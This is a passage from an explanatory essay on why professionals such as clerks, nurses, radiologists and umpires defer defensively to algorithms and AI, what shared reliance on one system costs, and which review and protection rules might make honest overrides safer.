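A verdict is at least a year away. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set trial readiness for about 6 December 2027. Those dates may now be later, because in September the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose changes to others.

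### Clerks, nurses and child-welfare screeners

Poland's labour offices had one of the lowest override rates on record. From 2014 until Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019, a computer sorted unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Observers of the scheme suggested that clerks lacked time, feared their supervisors or assumed that the computer was objective. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. It may also understate disagreement, since a clerk who disliked a profile could instead have changed how she recorded the person's answers.

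Rules often limit nurses' ability to override algorithms. National Nurses United, a US union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses in 2023, and 24% said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% said they could override it, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they could not override it. The union campaigns for limits on AI in hospitals, so its members' answers may not be typical. But when a nurse has no authority to override an algorithm, her compliance is not evidence that she is afraid to do so or agrees with it.

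Lisa Bannon described a case in between in *The Wall Street Journal* that year. An alert told Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in California, that her patient might have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She thought the alert was wrong because the patient's leukaemia could explain the reading that seemed to have triggered it. She could override it with a doctor's approval but risked discipline if she was wrong, so she drew the patient's blood, as the hospital's protocol required. This comes close to defensive deference, although a nurse might also follow a protocol simply because it is required.

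Requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides need not end useful disagreement with a score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate, with the help of a risk score drawn from government records. A software fault caused some wrong scores to appear, and in 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied how the workers responded. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had private signals, since they had heard the caller and the score did not take the allegation into account. Their behaviour doesn't rule out some defensive deference.

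### Answering for an outcome or for a method

Psychologists define accountability as the pressure to justify a decision to someone who will evaluate it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that this pressure improves judgement only under certain conditions. People think more carefully if they don't know what the evaluator wants to hear, and if they must justify how they decided instead of how things turned out. If they know the evaluator's opinion, they tend to adopt it.

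naviHealth's case managers knew what their supervisors wanted. The target also judged them on neither the patient's recovery nor the quality of their reasoning, but on how closely the stays matched a prediction. A form that only overriders must fill in has a related weakness. It makes a nurse explain her method when she disagrees with an alert, and asks nothing of a colleague who follows one without looking at the patient.

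Having to justify a method can also encourage defensive decisions. Artinger and colleagues described managers who hired consultants after making up their minds. These managers were paying for a procedure they could point to later. An algorithm can serve the same purpose if people expect evaluators to regard it as objective.

Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, used house prices to test how much people rely on algorithms. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value, saw an estimate from an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final figure. Some were deciding whether to sell. Others were reporting the value on a loan application, where they could expect someone to question it. When nobody mentioned accuracy, participants relied more on the algorithm for the loan application than for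 the sale. In a follow-up experiment on the loan application, participants told to be objective favoured the algorithm over the human more strongly than those told to be accurate.

Participants deciding on a sale relied more on an adviser, human or algorithmic, after learning that it had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. For the loan application, this information still increased reliance on the human but had less effect on reliance on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people who expect scrutiny pay more attention to the chance of an error. The evidence is indirect because the two tasks differ in more than accountability, but it suggests that having to justify a decision can push people towards an algorithm or away from it, depending on what they think the evaluator will notice.

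Some employers have begun to evaluate staff on whether they use AI. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that performance reviews would include questions about their AI use. Such questions reward employees for consulting an AI, but they can do that and still reject bad advice. Counting how many suggestions they accept would be closer to naviHealth's target. Workers don't necessarily defer to an AI just because others can see whether they rely on it. The Upwork workers followed an AI less when a recruiter could see their reliance on it.

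### Being overruled in front of a crowd

Mistakes are easier to measure in tennis than in hospitals or law courts, because a ball is either in or out. From 2006, professional players could challenge a call and have Hawk-Eye, a system of linked cameras, show on a stadium screen where the ball had landed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared umpires' original calls in 109 men's matches without this review and 589 with it. Hawk-Eye had recorded the ball in both sets of matches, so the researchers could also count the mistakes that nobody challenged.

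Umpires became more willing to call close balls in. For balls that landed up to 20 mm out, the share they wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls up to 20 mm inside the line, the share they wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Across all calls within 100 mm of the line, the error rate was 1.1 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Umpires showed no sign of growing careless because a machine would catch their mistakes.

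When an umpire wrongly calls a ball in during a rally, the reversal settles who won the point. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that too. Wrong "in" calls were more likely to be corrected (34%, against 22% for wrong "out" calls), so an umpire who cared only about reversals would have reason to lean towards "in" only if a reversed "out" call were more than about 1.6 times as unpleasant as a reversed "in" call.

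During matches, umpires also shifted their later close calls away from the kind of mistake that Hawk-Eye had publicly corrected, especially after a wrong "out" call. The shift was larger than after challenges that proved the umpire right, which suggests that being overruled matters more than being checked. Almog and colleagues can't tell whether embarrassment, the wish to avoid an argument or learning caused the shift. Formal ratings are an unlikely cause, because tennis officials did not use Hawk-Eye results in umpires' evaluations for the first couple of years.

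The tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only events they had observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance. But they cite two 2026 studies of baseball's new challenge system that also found umpires adjusting their calls during games.

An umpire decides before seeing the machine's answer, so he has no recommendation to follow or override. He is more like a doctor whose hospital uses software to check her decisions afterwards. Under this kind of review, fewer mistakes may not mean less harm. Almog and colleagues calculate that, if corrections cost nothing and both kinds of uncorrected mistake do equal harm, the change in umpires' calls makes review worth about 32% more. The change makes review worth less if a wrong "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a wrong "out" call.

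## What is lost when many professionals defer to the same AI?

When many professionals defer defensively to the same AI, the public loses the corrections they could have made, and the AI's maintainers lose evidence of its errors. Deferring protects each professional from blame, but it leads to shared error, where the same mistake occurs in many places at once because everyone relies on the same system. Overriding the AI too often also does harm, and can make evidence of its errors harder to find.

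### An example with 1,000 patients

In an example with invented numbers, an AI examines scans of 1,000 patients who all have a serious illness. It flags 950 and misses 50. Doctors using honest judgement would catch 20 of the misses and wrongly reject 10 of the correct flags. Doctors who defer defensively would change nothing. Doctors who override the AI to look skilled, like the weaker workers in Weitzner's model, might catch the same 20 misses but wrongly reject about 48 (5%) of the correct flags.

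| How doctors decide | Misses caught | Correct flags rejected | Patients left undiagnosed | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive deference | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Honest judgement | 20 | 10 | 40 | 97% |
| Overriding to look skilled | 20 | about 48 | about 78 | 93% |

Honest judgement does best because two-thirds of honest overrides are right, compared with about 30% of those meant to impress. A hospital couldn't get the same result by telling doctors to override 3% of the time. If the doctors chose cases at random, they would catch one or two misses, reject 28 or 29 correct flags and leave about 77 patients undiagnosed. The benchmark is the rate that honest judgement produces, which depends on how good the doctors and the AI are. The example leaves out healthy patients, whom false alarms can harm.

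### The same mistake in every hospital

If 200 hospitals each had 1,000 such patients, defensive deference would leave 10,000 people undiagnosed instead of 8,000. The total would be the same if each hospital used a different AI that missed 50 patients. But if they all used the same AI, it would tend to miss the same kinds of patient everywhere, and a second opinion would be worth much less. A patient whom the AI missed would get the same answer at any other hospital where doctors deferred to it. If doctors instead used honest judgement and each independently had a 40% chance of catching the miss, two in a row would overlook it 36% of the time.

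Economists and computer scientists call shared reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than any of its users. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of applicants, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm.

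For example, suppose three applicants are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60%. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model, a standard description of imperfect rankings. Under this model, a firm's hire is worth the following on average.

| | Other firm ranks applicants itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
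|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks applicants itself | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each of the two firms gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. But when both use it, each gets 123.6, compared with 124.1 if neither did. The firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's next choice, whereas a separate ranking would have given it a new chance to spot someone the algorithm had undervalued.

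The loss in this example is less than half a percent, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. The result also depends on firms competing for the same people. Radiologists in different hospitals don't take patients from one another, so a more accurate AI can reduce the total number of missed illnesses even if they all use it. But one court decision can become a precedent for the next, and *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that small errors from a shared legal AI could therefore build up unnoticed.

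Another concern is that the same people will lose out everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with a 2022 measure of how often systems built from shared components reject the same individuals. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't leave more people jobless if the number of jobs is fixed. Someone one firm rejects may be the next firm's first choice. But the number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so this reply doesn't apply to a patient whose illness the AI can't detect. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

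Buying AI from different companies may not restore much variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. At that level, averaging three models reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

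That figure probably overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that judging whether models agree too much requires first deciding how much agreement to expect. Spiro also found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, after ChatGPT appeared. But the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

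### Overrides as reports of a fault

Overrides that prove right can alert a hospital, software company or regulator to a systematic fault. The clearest evidence comes from older hospital software that follows fixed rules, such as one that reminds staff to check a patient's allergies. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) studied the reasons staff typed when they overrode these alerts. The comments revealed faults in 26% of the active rules, which the paper treats as a minimum. Angry comments predicted whether a rule was broken, but the number of comments about it didn't.

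The same researchers had earlier collected 68 faults from American health care institutions. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, people most often discovered the faults because a user complained, for example to a help desk. A student found five by chance while reading the reasons for overrides.

A sudden change in the number of overrides can also reveal a problem with an alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) looked for such changes among about 1,500 alerts at the Mayo Clinic. In April 2023, overrides rose sharply for an alert about isolating infectious patients. Technicians found no error in its logic, but the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time, and the alert did not suit the new practice.

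Nobody would have seen these warnings if staff had complied with every alert. But overrides are less informative when staff override almost everything. Eleven of the Mayo Clinic's alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time. *Why do users override alerts?* reports that staff don't accept about 90% of clinical alerts. An AI's faults would be similarly hard to spot if many doctors overrode it just to look skilled.

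The faulty child-welfare scores in Allegheny County, described in the previous section, show what overrides can reveal about a predictive tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the software sometimes recorded zeros in place of facts about a family. The county began using the tool in August 2016 and discovered the error only some time later.

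Workers had already been correcting for some of the errors. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they ordered investigations for almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores then received services, compared with 15% of the others. If workers had followed the scores, fewer of these families would have been investigated, and the county would have had less evidence that the scores were wrong.

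Hedden and Raghavan think a similar failure to learn is perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture. A good new treatment might happen to fail for its first few patients. If all doctors learn from the same record and choose whatever looks best so far, they may never try it again. But if several groups keep separate records, one of them may have better luck with the treatment and keep using it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to miss the better of two options.

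They add that a few people who don't strictly follow the recommendations can be enough to prevent this, but defensive deference removes those people. It also weakens another of their remedies, combining many separate judgements into one shared algorithm. Their simulations show that this can work better than leaving the judgements separate, but the algorithm can't include doubts that doctors keep to themselves.

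### When agreement counts as skill

In the 1,000-patient example, the deferring doctors agree with the AI 100% of the time and the honest ones 97%. A hospital that treated agreement as a measure of competence would rank the deferring doctors first, although they leave ten more patients undiagnosed. This ranking would also give the honest doctors a reason to stop overriding the AI. Agreement would then rise, and the hospital might take this as proof that the AI had improved.

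Real agreement rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs at a large American health system. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year after it arrived, and 12% by the second year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say that the radiologists may have learned when the AI was reliable or may have succumbed to automation bias. Defensive deference would produce the same decline. Patients' death rates barely changed after the AI arrived, which is somewhat reassuring, but whether a patient dies depends on much more than how one scan is read.

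Even a hospital that grades doctors against an answer key can reward agreement with the AI, if the key contains the AI's mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested this with 51 high-school students who looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. The AI was trained on labels from a public database, and the researchers first graded the students against labels from the same database. By this standard, the AI's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%.

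A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then judged the X-rays independently. The panel called 23 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the AI's help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The panel found arthritis in five knees that the database called healthy. Under the original labels, a student would have lost a mark for noticing it in one of those knees and gained one for agreeing with an AI that had missed it. But the panel members often disagreed with one another, so their answers may be no more accurate than the database's.

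Mistakes can also pass into the next version of an AI if its developer trains it on doctors' final reports. In the 1,000-patient example, deferring doctors would label all 50 missed patients as healthy, and the new version would learn to miss similar patients. Honest doctors would correctly label 20 of them, but would also mislabel ten patients whom the AI had correctly flagged.

### How a mild bias could last

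Suppose software wrongly recommends refusing one in every 100 valid claims for a welfare benefit. A clerk who handles 500 valid claims a year would see five of these mistakes and might think each was a fluke. Across 1,000 such clerks, the software would make 5,000 mistakes a year. If the clerks overrode it and recorded why, someone reading all their reasons might notice that most of the claimants had recently moved house. If every clerk deferred, the refusals would not be recorded as mistakes, and each clerk would have only five cases in which to spot the pattern.

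*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about institutions that stop depending on human judgement. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to do the work. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI replaces these people, governments could drift away from what citizens want even if elections continue. An economy that serves people less could also make government serve them less, for instance if companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence legislation.

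Their argument is mainly about replacing people, but an official who always follows an AI provides little more of a check than having no official. Poland's labour offices came close to this, as clerks there almost never changed the computer's profiles.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible future and don't measure how often officials defer. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. Biases may also fade where something counteracts them. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents initially made very similar choices. Whether the similarity lasted depended on the market's institutions, not on which AI models the agents used. Popular companies can become busy or expensive, which gives customers a reason to look elsewhere, but doctors get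 no similar reason to depart from an AI's diagnosis when everyone else follows it too.

### When the AI is better than its users

If an AI is much better than the people using it, deferring to it saves lives. Suppose a new version of the AI in the example misses only 10 of the 1,000 patients. If doctors still caught 40% of its misses and rejected about 1% of its correct flags, they would leave about 16 patients undiagnosed, six more than if they always followed it. Doctors with these habits do more harm than good by overriding the AI once it misses fewer than about 26 patients in 1,000. Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges already seem to be in this position, since they did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

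Doctors who knew how accurate the new version was would need stronger evidence to override it, so a fall in their override rate would not in itself be a bad sign.

Hospitals can also find errors without waiting for anyone to disagree with the AI. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a system that tests each AI in "silent mode" before clinicians see its results, then tracks its accuracy by age, sex, race or ethnicity, and type of scan. If accuracy falls too far for one group, the hospital retests the AI and returns to an earlier version if the problem remains. Hedden and Raghavan note that a single shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the algorithm's effects are easier to trace. Correcting that algorithm could also fix the problem everywhere it is used at once.

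These checks still require someone to establish the right answers. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025) explains that radiologists have to label scans by hand, so most reviews cover only small samples. It proposes using a group of other models to monitor each result without these labels. That would be cheaper, but it could miss mistakes that all the models share.

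Patients' later outcomes can also reveal mistakes, though often only for a few patients. In the study of lung clots, only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, the radiologist and the AI agreed on 54% of the follow-up scans that there was no clot. In those cases, the first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

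Honest overrides can make audits far more efficient. Suppose the 1,000 ill patients are among 10,000 people who have scans, and the AI correctly clears the 9,000 healthy ones. It then gives 9,050 all-clears, of which 50 are wrong. A random check of 110 all-clears would find fewer than one missed illness on average. If doctors overrode 110 all-clears and were right about 20, a review of those 110 cases would find 20 missed illnesses. The hospital would still need random checks to find the other 30, which no doctor had noticed.

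## Which rules make honest disagreement with an AI safer?

When outcomes are easy to measure, the most promising rule is to judge professionals on how often they are right, without showing evaluators what the AI advised. The alternatives for rare or hidden outcomes are weaker and mostly untested. A good rule should make people less likely to follow advice they believe is wrong, without rewarding them for overriding good advice to look skilled. Many proposals achieve one of these aims but undermine the other.

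### Hiding the advice from evaluators

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows that employers benefit from seeing more of the results of an expert's decisions, but not always from seeing more of the decisions themselves. If her employer can see her decisions and one option would make her look much more able than another, the expert will choose that option regardless of her evidence.

Suppose half of all radiologists are able, and half of all scans show a bleed. Able radiologists recognise every bleed, but when there is none they do no better than a coin toss. Other radiologists guess on every scan. Evaluators see each report and later learn the truth. If a radiologist reports a bleed, they put the chance that she is able at 2/3 if she is right and 1/2 if she is wrong. If she reports no bleed, they put it at 1/2 if she is right and zero if she is wrong. Reporting a bleed never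 earns her a lower rating than reporting none, so she reports one on every scan and is right half the time.

If evaluators instead learn only whether she was right, they put the chance that she is able at 3/5 when she was right and 1/3 when she was wrong. She therefore does best by reporting what she sees, and she is right 62.5% of the time. Evaluators also learn something about her ability, which they couldn't do when everyone gave the same answer.

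Secrecy isn't always better. If able radiologists also correctly cleared at least 75% of the healthy scans, they could safely report honestly even when evaluators see the reports, and the evaluators would learn more from seeing them. Prat finds that hiding decisions helps only when one decision suggests much higher ability than the other.

Hiding an AI's advice from evaluators can make honest disagreement safer, because they can no longer judge a worker by whether she agreed with it. In the herding model, a radiologist always follows the AI if evaluators think that able radiologists share its signal. If they saw only whether she was right, she would follow the AI only when she thought it more likely right than wrong. Hiding the advice also removes the reward for overriding it just to look skilled. In the version of Weitzner's model where unskilled workers are right 60% of the time, the AI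 80% and skilled workers 90%, hiding the advice would raise accuracy from 79.5% to the efficient level of 85%.

In Almog's Upwork experiment, workers used the AI more and made fewer mistakes when the recruiter saw only their accuracy and not how much they relied on the AI. Almog had promised every group that they would be judged only on accuracy, so that promise alone is not enough.

The practical obstacle is that AI systems keep records, which the law may require and hospitals need to find the AI's faults. A hospital could let technicians see every override without names, and let managers see each doctor's accuracy but not the AI's advice. The *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a Senate bill, takes a step in this direction. According to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress, it would generally stop health care employers from sharing override data about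 an identifiable worker. But they could still share the data in malpractice cases, so the bill would do little to reduce a radiologist's fear of a jury.

The timing of disclosure also matters. Prat shows that visible decisions cause less conformity when results are visible too, because experts are then harmed if they try to look able and fail. A hospital that publishes override rates every month but learns patients' outcomes a year later therefore encourages doctors to defer to the AI. Prat points to a 1992 study in which American pension funds earned less than mutual funds, although professional investors monitored the pension funds closely. Pension fund managers had to explain their strategies to those investors, while mutual fund customers looked mainly at returns. The comparison fits the theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

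### When an AI should give no advice

Nobody can blame a professional for ignoring advice she never received, and McLaughlin and Spiess use their model of safe and risky choices to argue for withholding some recommendations. The extra penalty for a mistake made against the AI's advice can distort her decisions so much that she would do better with no advice.

They attribute the extra penalty partly to audits and lawsuits, and partly to psychology. People tend to feel losses more strongly than gains, and a professional who ignored good advice may compare her result with the one that following it would have produced. Withholding the advice from the professional would help with that regret, but hiding it only from evaluators would not.

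In one of their examples, a doctor chooses between a safe treatment and a risky one. The chance that the risky one goes badly is the average of two numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. She has one number and the AI has the other. The AI gives her its own estimate of the risk, which always lies between 25% and 75%, and she reads anything above 50% as advice to choose the safe treatment.

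Suppose needless caution and a failed risk are equally harmful, so she should take the risk whenever the combined chance of a bad outcome is below 50%. But if a risk goes badly after the AI advised against it, she suffers three times as much as from any other mistake. She will then ignore the advice only if the combined chance is 25% or less. The AI's number alone always puts the combined chance above 25%, so she follows every recommendation to play it safe, even when her own evidence shows it is wrong.

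The AI could instead withhold all estimates between about 40% and 60%. In those cases she would decide on her own evidence, without risking extra blame. The table shows how often her decision would be wrong.

| Estimates the doctor sees | If she fears the extra blame | If she does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| All | 35.4% | 33.3% |
| Only those below 40% or above 60% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

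A doctor who is afraid to contradict the AI does better without seeing estimates near 50%, because they contain little information, yet those just above 50% still count as advice. Withholding them slightly hurts a doctor without this fear, so a hospital should look for evidence of defensive deference before it withholds any estimates.

For AI systems that give only yes-or-no advice, McLaughlin and Spiess also recommend adding a "don't know" answer, which gives the doctor more information and more freedom. If the designers choose the right cases for it, the doctor and the AI together will do at least as well on average as either alone. Their model also implies that when a professional already sees a risk score, adding an explicit recommendation only distorts her choice.

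Remedies that withhold the AI's advice give nobody a new reason to show off by contradicting it. But they work only if evaluators treat the absence of advice as neutral, and McLaughlin and Spiess warn that a missing score may itself suggest high or low risk. A lawyer could also find the withheld estimate if the software saved it.

### Recording an opinion before seeing the AI's

Some hospitals could require doctors to record their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI, but the rule would also need to improve decisions.

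In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight recorded provisional answers first. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its answers from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded their own first.

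Those who answered first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the findings that radiologists dispute least, they were right in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right in 94% of cases, compared with 96% for the others. Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%. With so few participants, most of these differences could be due to chance.

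The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or 5% of those that differed from the AI's. The AI was more accurate than they were, so many of them probably held on to their first opinions too firmly. Nobody was judging their careers, which suggests that giving an early answer can in itself make people reluctant to change it. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but times varied so much that a moderate delay from answering first could have gone unnoticed.

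Later research is less consistent, and suggests that forming an opinion before seeing the AI's doesn't guarantee an independent final one. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's evidence ended up agreeing with the AI more than physicians who used it throughout. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts moved about halfway from their independent estimates towards the AI's, whether this helped or hurt, and that time pressure strengthened the AI's influence.

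A record of first opinions may be more valuable as evidence of skill. Weitzner's weaker workers override the AI because their manager can't see how good their signals are. If a hospital judged skill only by the accuracy of first opinions, a doctor would lose nothing by accepting the AI's better answer afterward. The Upwork experiment did not test this, because the recruiter never saw how accurate workers' first answers were.

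Evaluators who see both a doctor's first and final opinions may read a change of mind as weakness. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models a committee whose members discuss a question before they vote. In the model, if outsiders can see that a member changed position, less able members vote for their original view even when they believe it is wrong. A hospital that wants doctors to change their minds should therefore score the two opinions separately and keep individual changes out of performance reviews.

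Asking for reasons before the AI's answer appears also needs care. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) asked ophthalmologists about possible designs for an AI that examines images of the eye. The clinician gives an opinion and can explain it before seeing the AI's answer, so disagreeing with the AI requires no extra writing. But the box for reasons appears only if she reports disease. If filling it in were compulsory, a busy clinician would have a small incentive to report a healthy eye.

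### Checking agreement as strictly as disagreement

Many organisations review every decision that overrides an AI recommendation but rarely review decisions that follow one. A fairer rule would give both kinds of decision the same chance of review, rather than reviewing equal numbers of each.

Suppose doctors make 1,000 decisions and override the AI in 50 of them. The hospital reviews all 50 overrides and a random 50 of the 950 recommendations they followed. If mistakes are discovered only through review, the hospital finds every mistaken override but only one in 19 of the mistakes made by following the AI. A doctor who cares only about blame would override only when she was more than 95% sure that the AI was wrong. If the hospital instead reviewed a random 10% of both groups, it would examine five overrides and 95 followed recommendations, and she would need to be only 50% sure. Technicians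 could still read the other 45 overrides, with the doctors' names removed, to look for faults in the AI.

Random sampling also solves much of the paperwork problem. Requiring a form only for overrides discourages them, but asking for reasons in all 1,000 cases would waste hours. The hospital could instead ask for reasons in 30 randomly chosen cases, after the doctor has decided. She can't avoid the request by agreeing with the AI, and the hospital collects fewer forms than it would by asking about every override.

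Equal review alone does not stop overrides made for show. In Weitzner's model, the manager sees every outcome, yet weaker workers still override the AI because he also sees who disagreed with it. Reviewers should therefore judge the decision without knowing what the AI advised. It would also help if they didn't know how the patient fared, since a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless. The case for these rules rests on arithmetic and related research into accountability, because trials in hospitals and courts are lacking.

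### Accuracy over many cases

Judging a doctor on hundreds of cases rather than one failed override makes luck matter less and discourages bad overrides as much as bad agreement. But two doctors may differ in only a few of those cases, so even a long record may not distinguish them reliably.

In the previous section's example, honest doctors correctly diagnosed 960 of 1,000 ill patients and deferring doctors diagnosed 950. If a hospital compared one doctor of each kind after 1,000 such patients each, the honest doctor would have fewer correct diagnoses about one time in eight, by chance. A single year of such results would be a poor basis for anyone's pay. Pooling several years would help, as would comparing whole departments that use different rules.

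The score should also count serious mistakes more heavily. If a missed bleed is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a radiologist judged only on her percentage of correct answers would have a reason to ignore small risks of serious harm. The correct answers used for scoring must come from a source other than the AI, or the score will again count agreement with the AI as accuracy.

### Protection when an override fails

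An employer could pay a bonus for successful overrides of an AI or protect people whose overrides fail. Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, find that protection is cheaper. They model experts who propose risky projects, but overriding an AI can put a professional's reputation at similar risk.

Suppose a hospital wants doctors to override the AI whenever they are at least 60% sure it is wrong. A doctor who is exactly 60% sure needs an extra incentive worth 12 units on average. The hospital could offer her a bonus of 20 if the override succeeds, which she expects 60% of the time, or compensation of 30 if it fails, which she expects 40% of the time. But most doctors who override are surer than she is. If 80% of all overrides succeed, the bonus costs the hospital an average of 16 per override, while the compensation costs only 6.

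Compensation can take forms other than money, such as a guarantee that the doctor keeps her post or a rule that her file must record whether the decision was defensible when she made it. Lukyanov and colleagues find that an employer should never provide enough compensation to remove all the excess caution, because changing the last few decisions would gain almost nothing, while the protection would still cost the employer something.

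Confidential checks can replace some of this protection. When a colleague vetoes a bad proposal, the expert's reputation suffers as much as if the project had failed if the veto is public, but less if it stays private. In the paper's numerical example, further compensation becomes unnecessary once reviewers catch 5% of bad proposals with private vetoes, or 7% with public ones. Much stronger review could make experts too bold.

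The experts in this model do not know how able they are. If they did, protecting only failed overrides could backfire. In Weitzner's model, a penalty for failure deters less skilled workers from overriding before it deters skilled ones, so removing the penalty would make it safer to override just to look skilled.

In 2026, California's legislature passed AB 2575, a bill to protect health workers who disagree with an AI. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version that barred retaliation against workers who overrode the technology or complied with it. Capitol Weekly describes the bill more narrowly, as protection from retaliation based solely on an override within the worker's scope of practice. The federal bill would also bar employers from punishing clinicians for permitted overrides, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2997 (119th) Bill Overview*.

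Protecting doctors whether they follow or override the AI is less likely to encourage needless overrides, but it changes less than one might expect. Suppose a doctor faces 30 units of blame for wrongly overriding the AI and 10 for wrongly following it. If a law removed four-fifths of both, the ratio would stay the same, and a doctor who cared only about blame would still need to be 75% sure that the AI was wrong before overriding it. If she also counted harm to the patient as 10 units, whichever choice caused it, the law would lower the certainty she needs from 67% to 57%. Two-sided protection therefore helps doctors who already care about their patients, because it gives that concern more weight relative to blame. The American Medical Association's November proposal would instead raise the certainty doctors need if it mainly protected those who follow the AI.

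Someone must also decide which overrides deserve protection. Azra Bihorac's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September partly because it would have made the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* objects that the bill would have prevented hospitals from taking action against a worker even when a patient was harmed. A medical review panel could better tell a reasonable override that failed from a careless one than a labour official could. Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. Bihorac points out that this law leaves open what happens to a clinician who uses that judgement to resist a system her employer has bought.

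### Job security

A professional who can't easily lose her job has less reason to protect her reputation. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) models an expert who chooses between general advice, which reveals nothing about her competence, and more specific advice, which is better on average but tests her competence. Following an AI can resemble giving general advice if evaluators learn little about the professional's competence from it.

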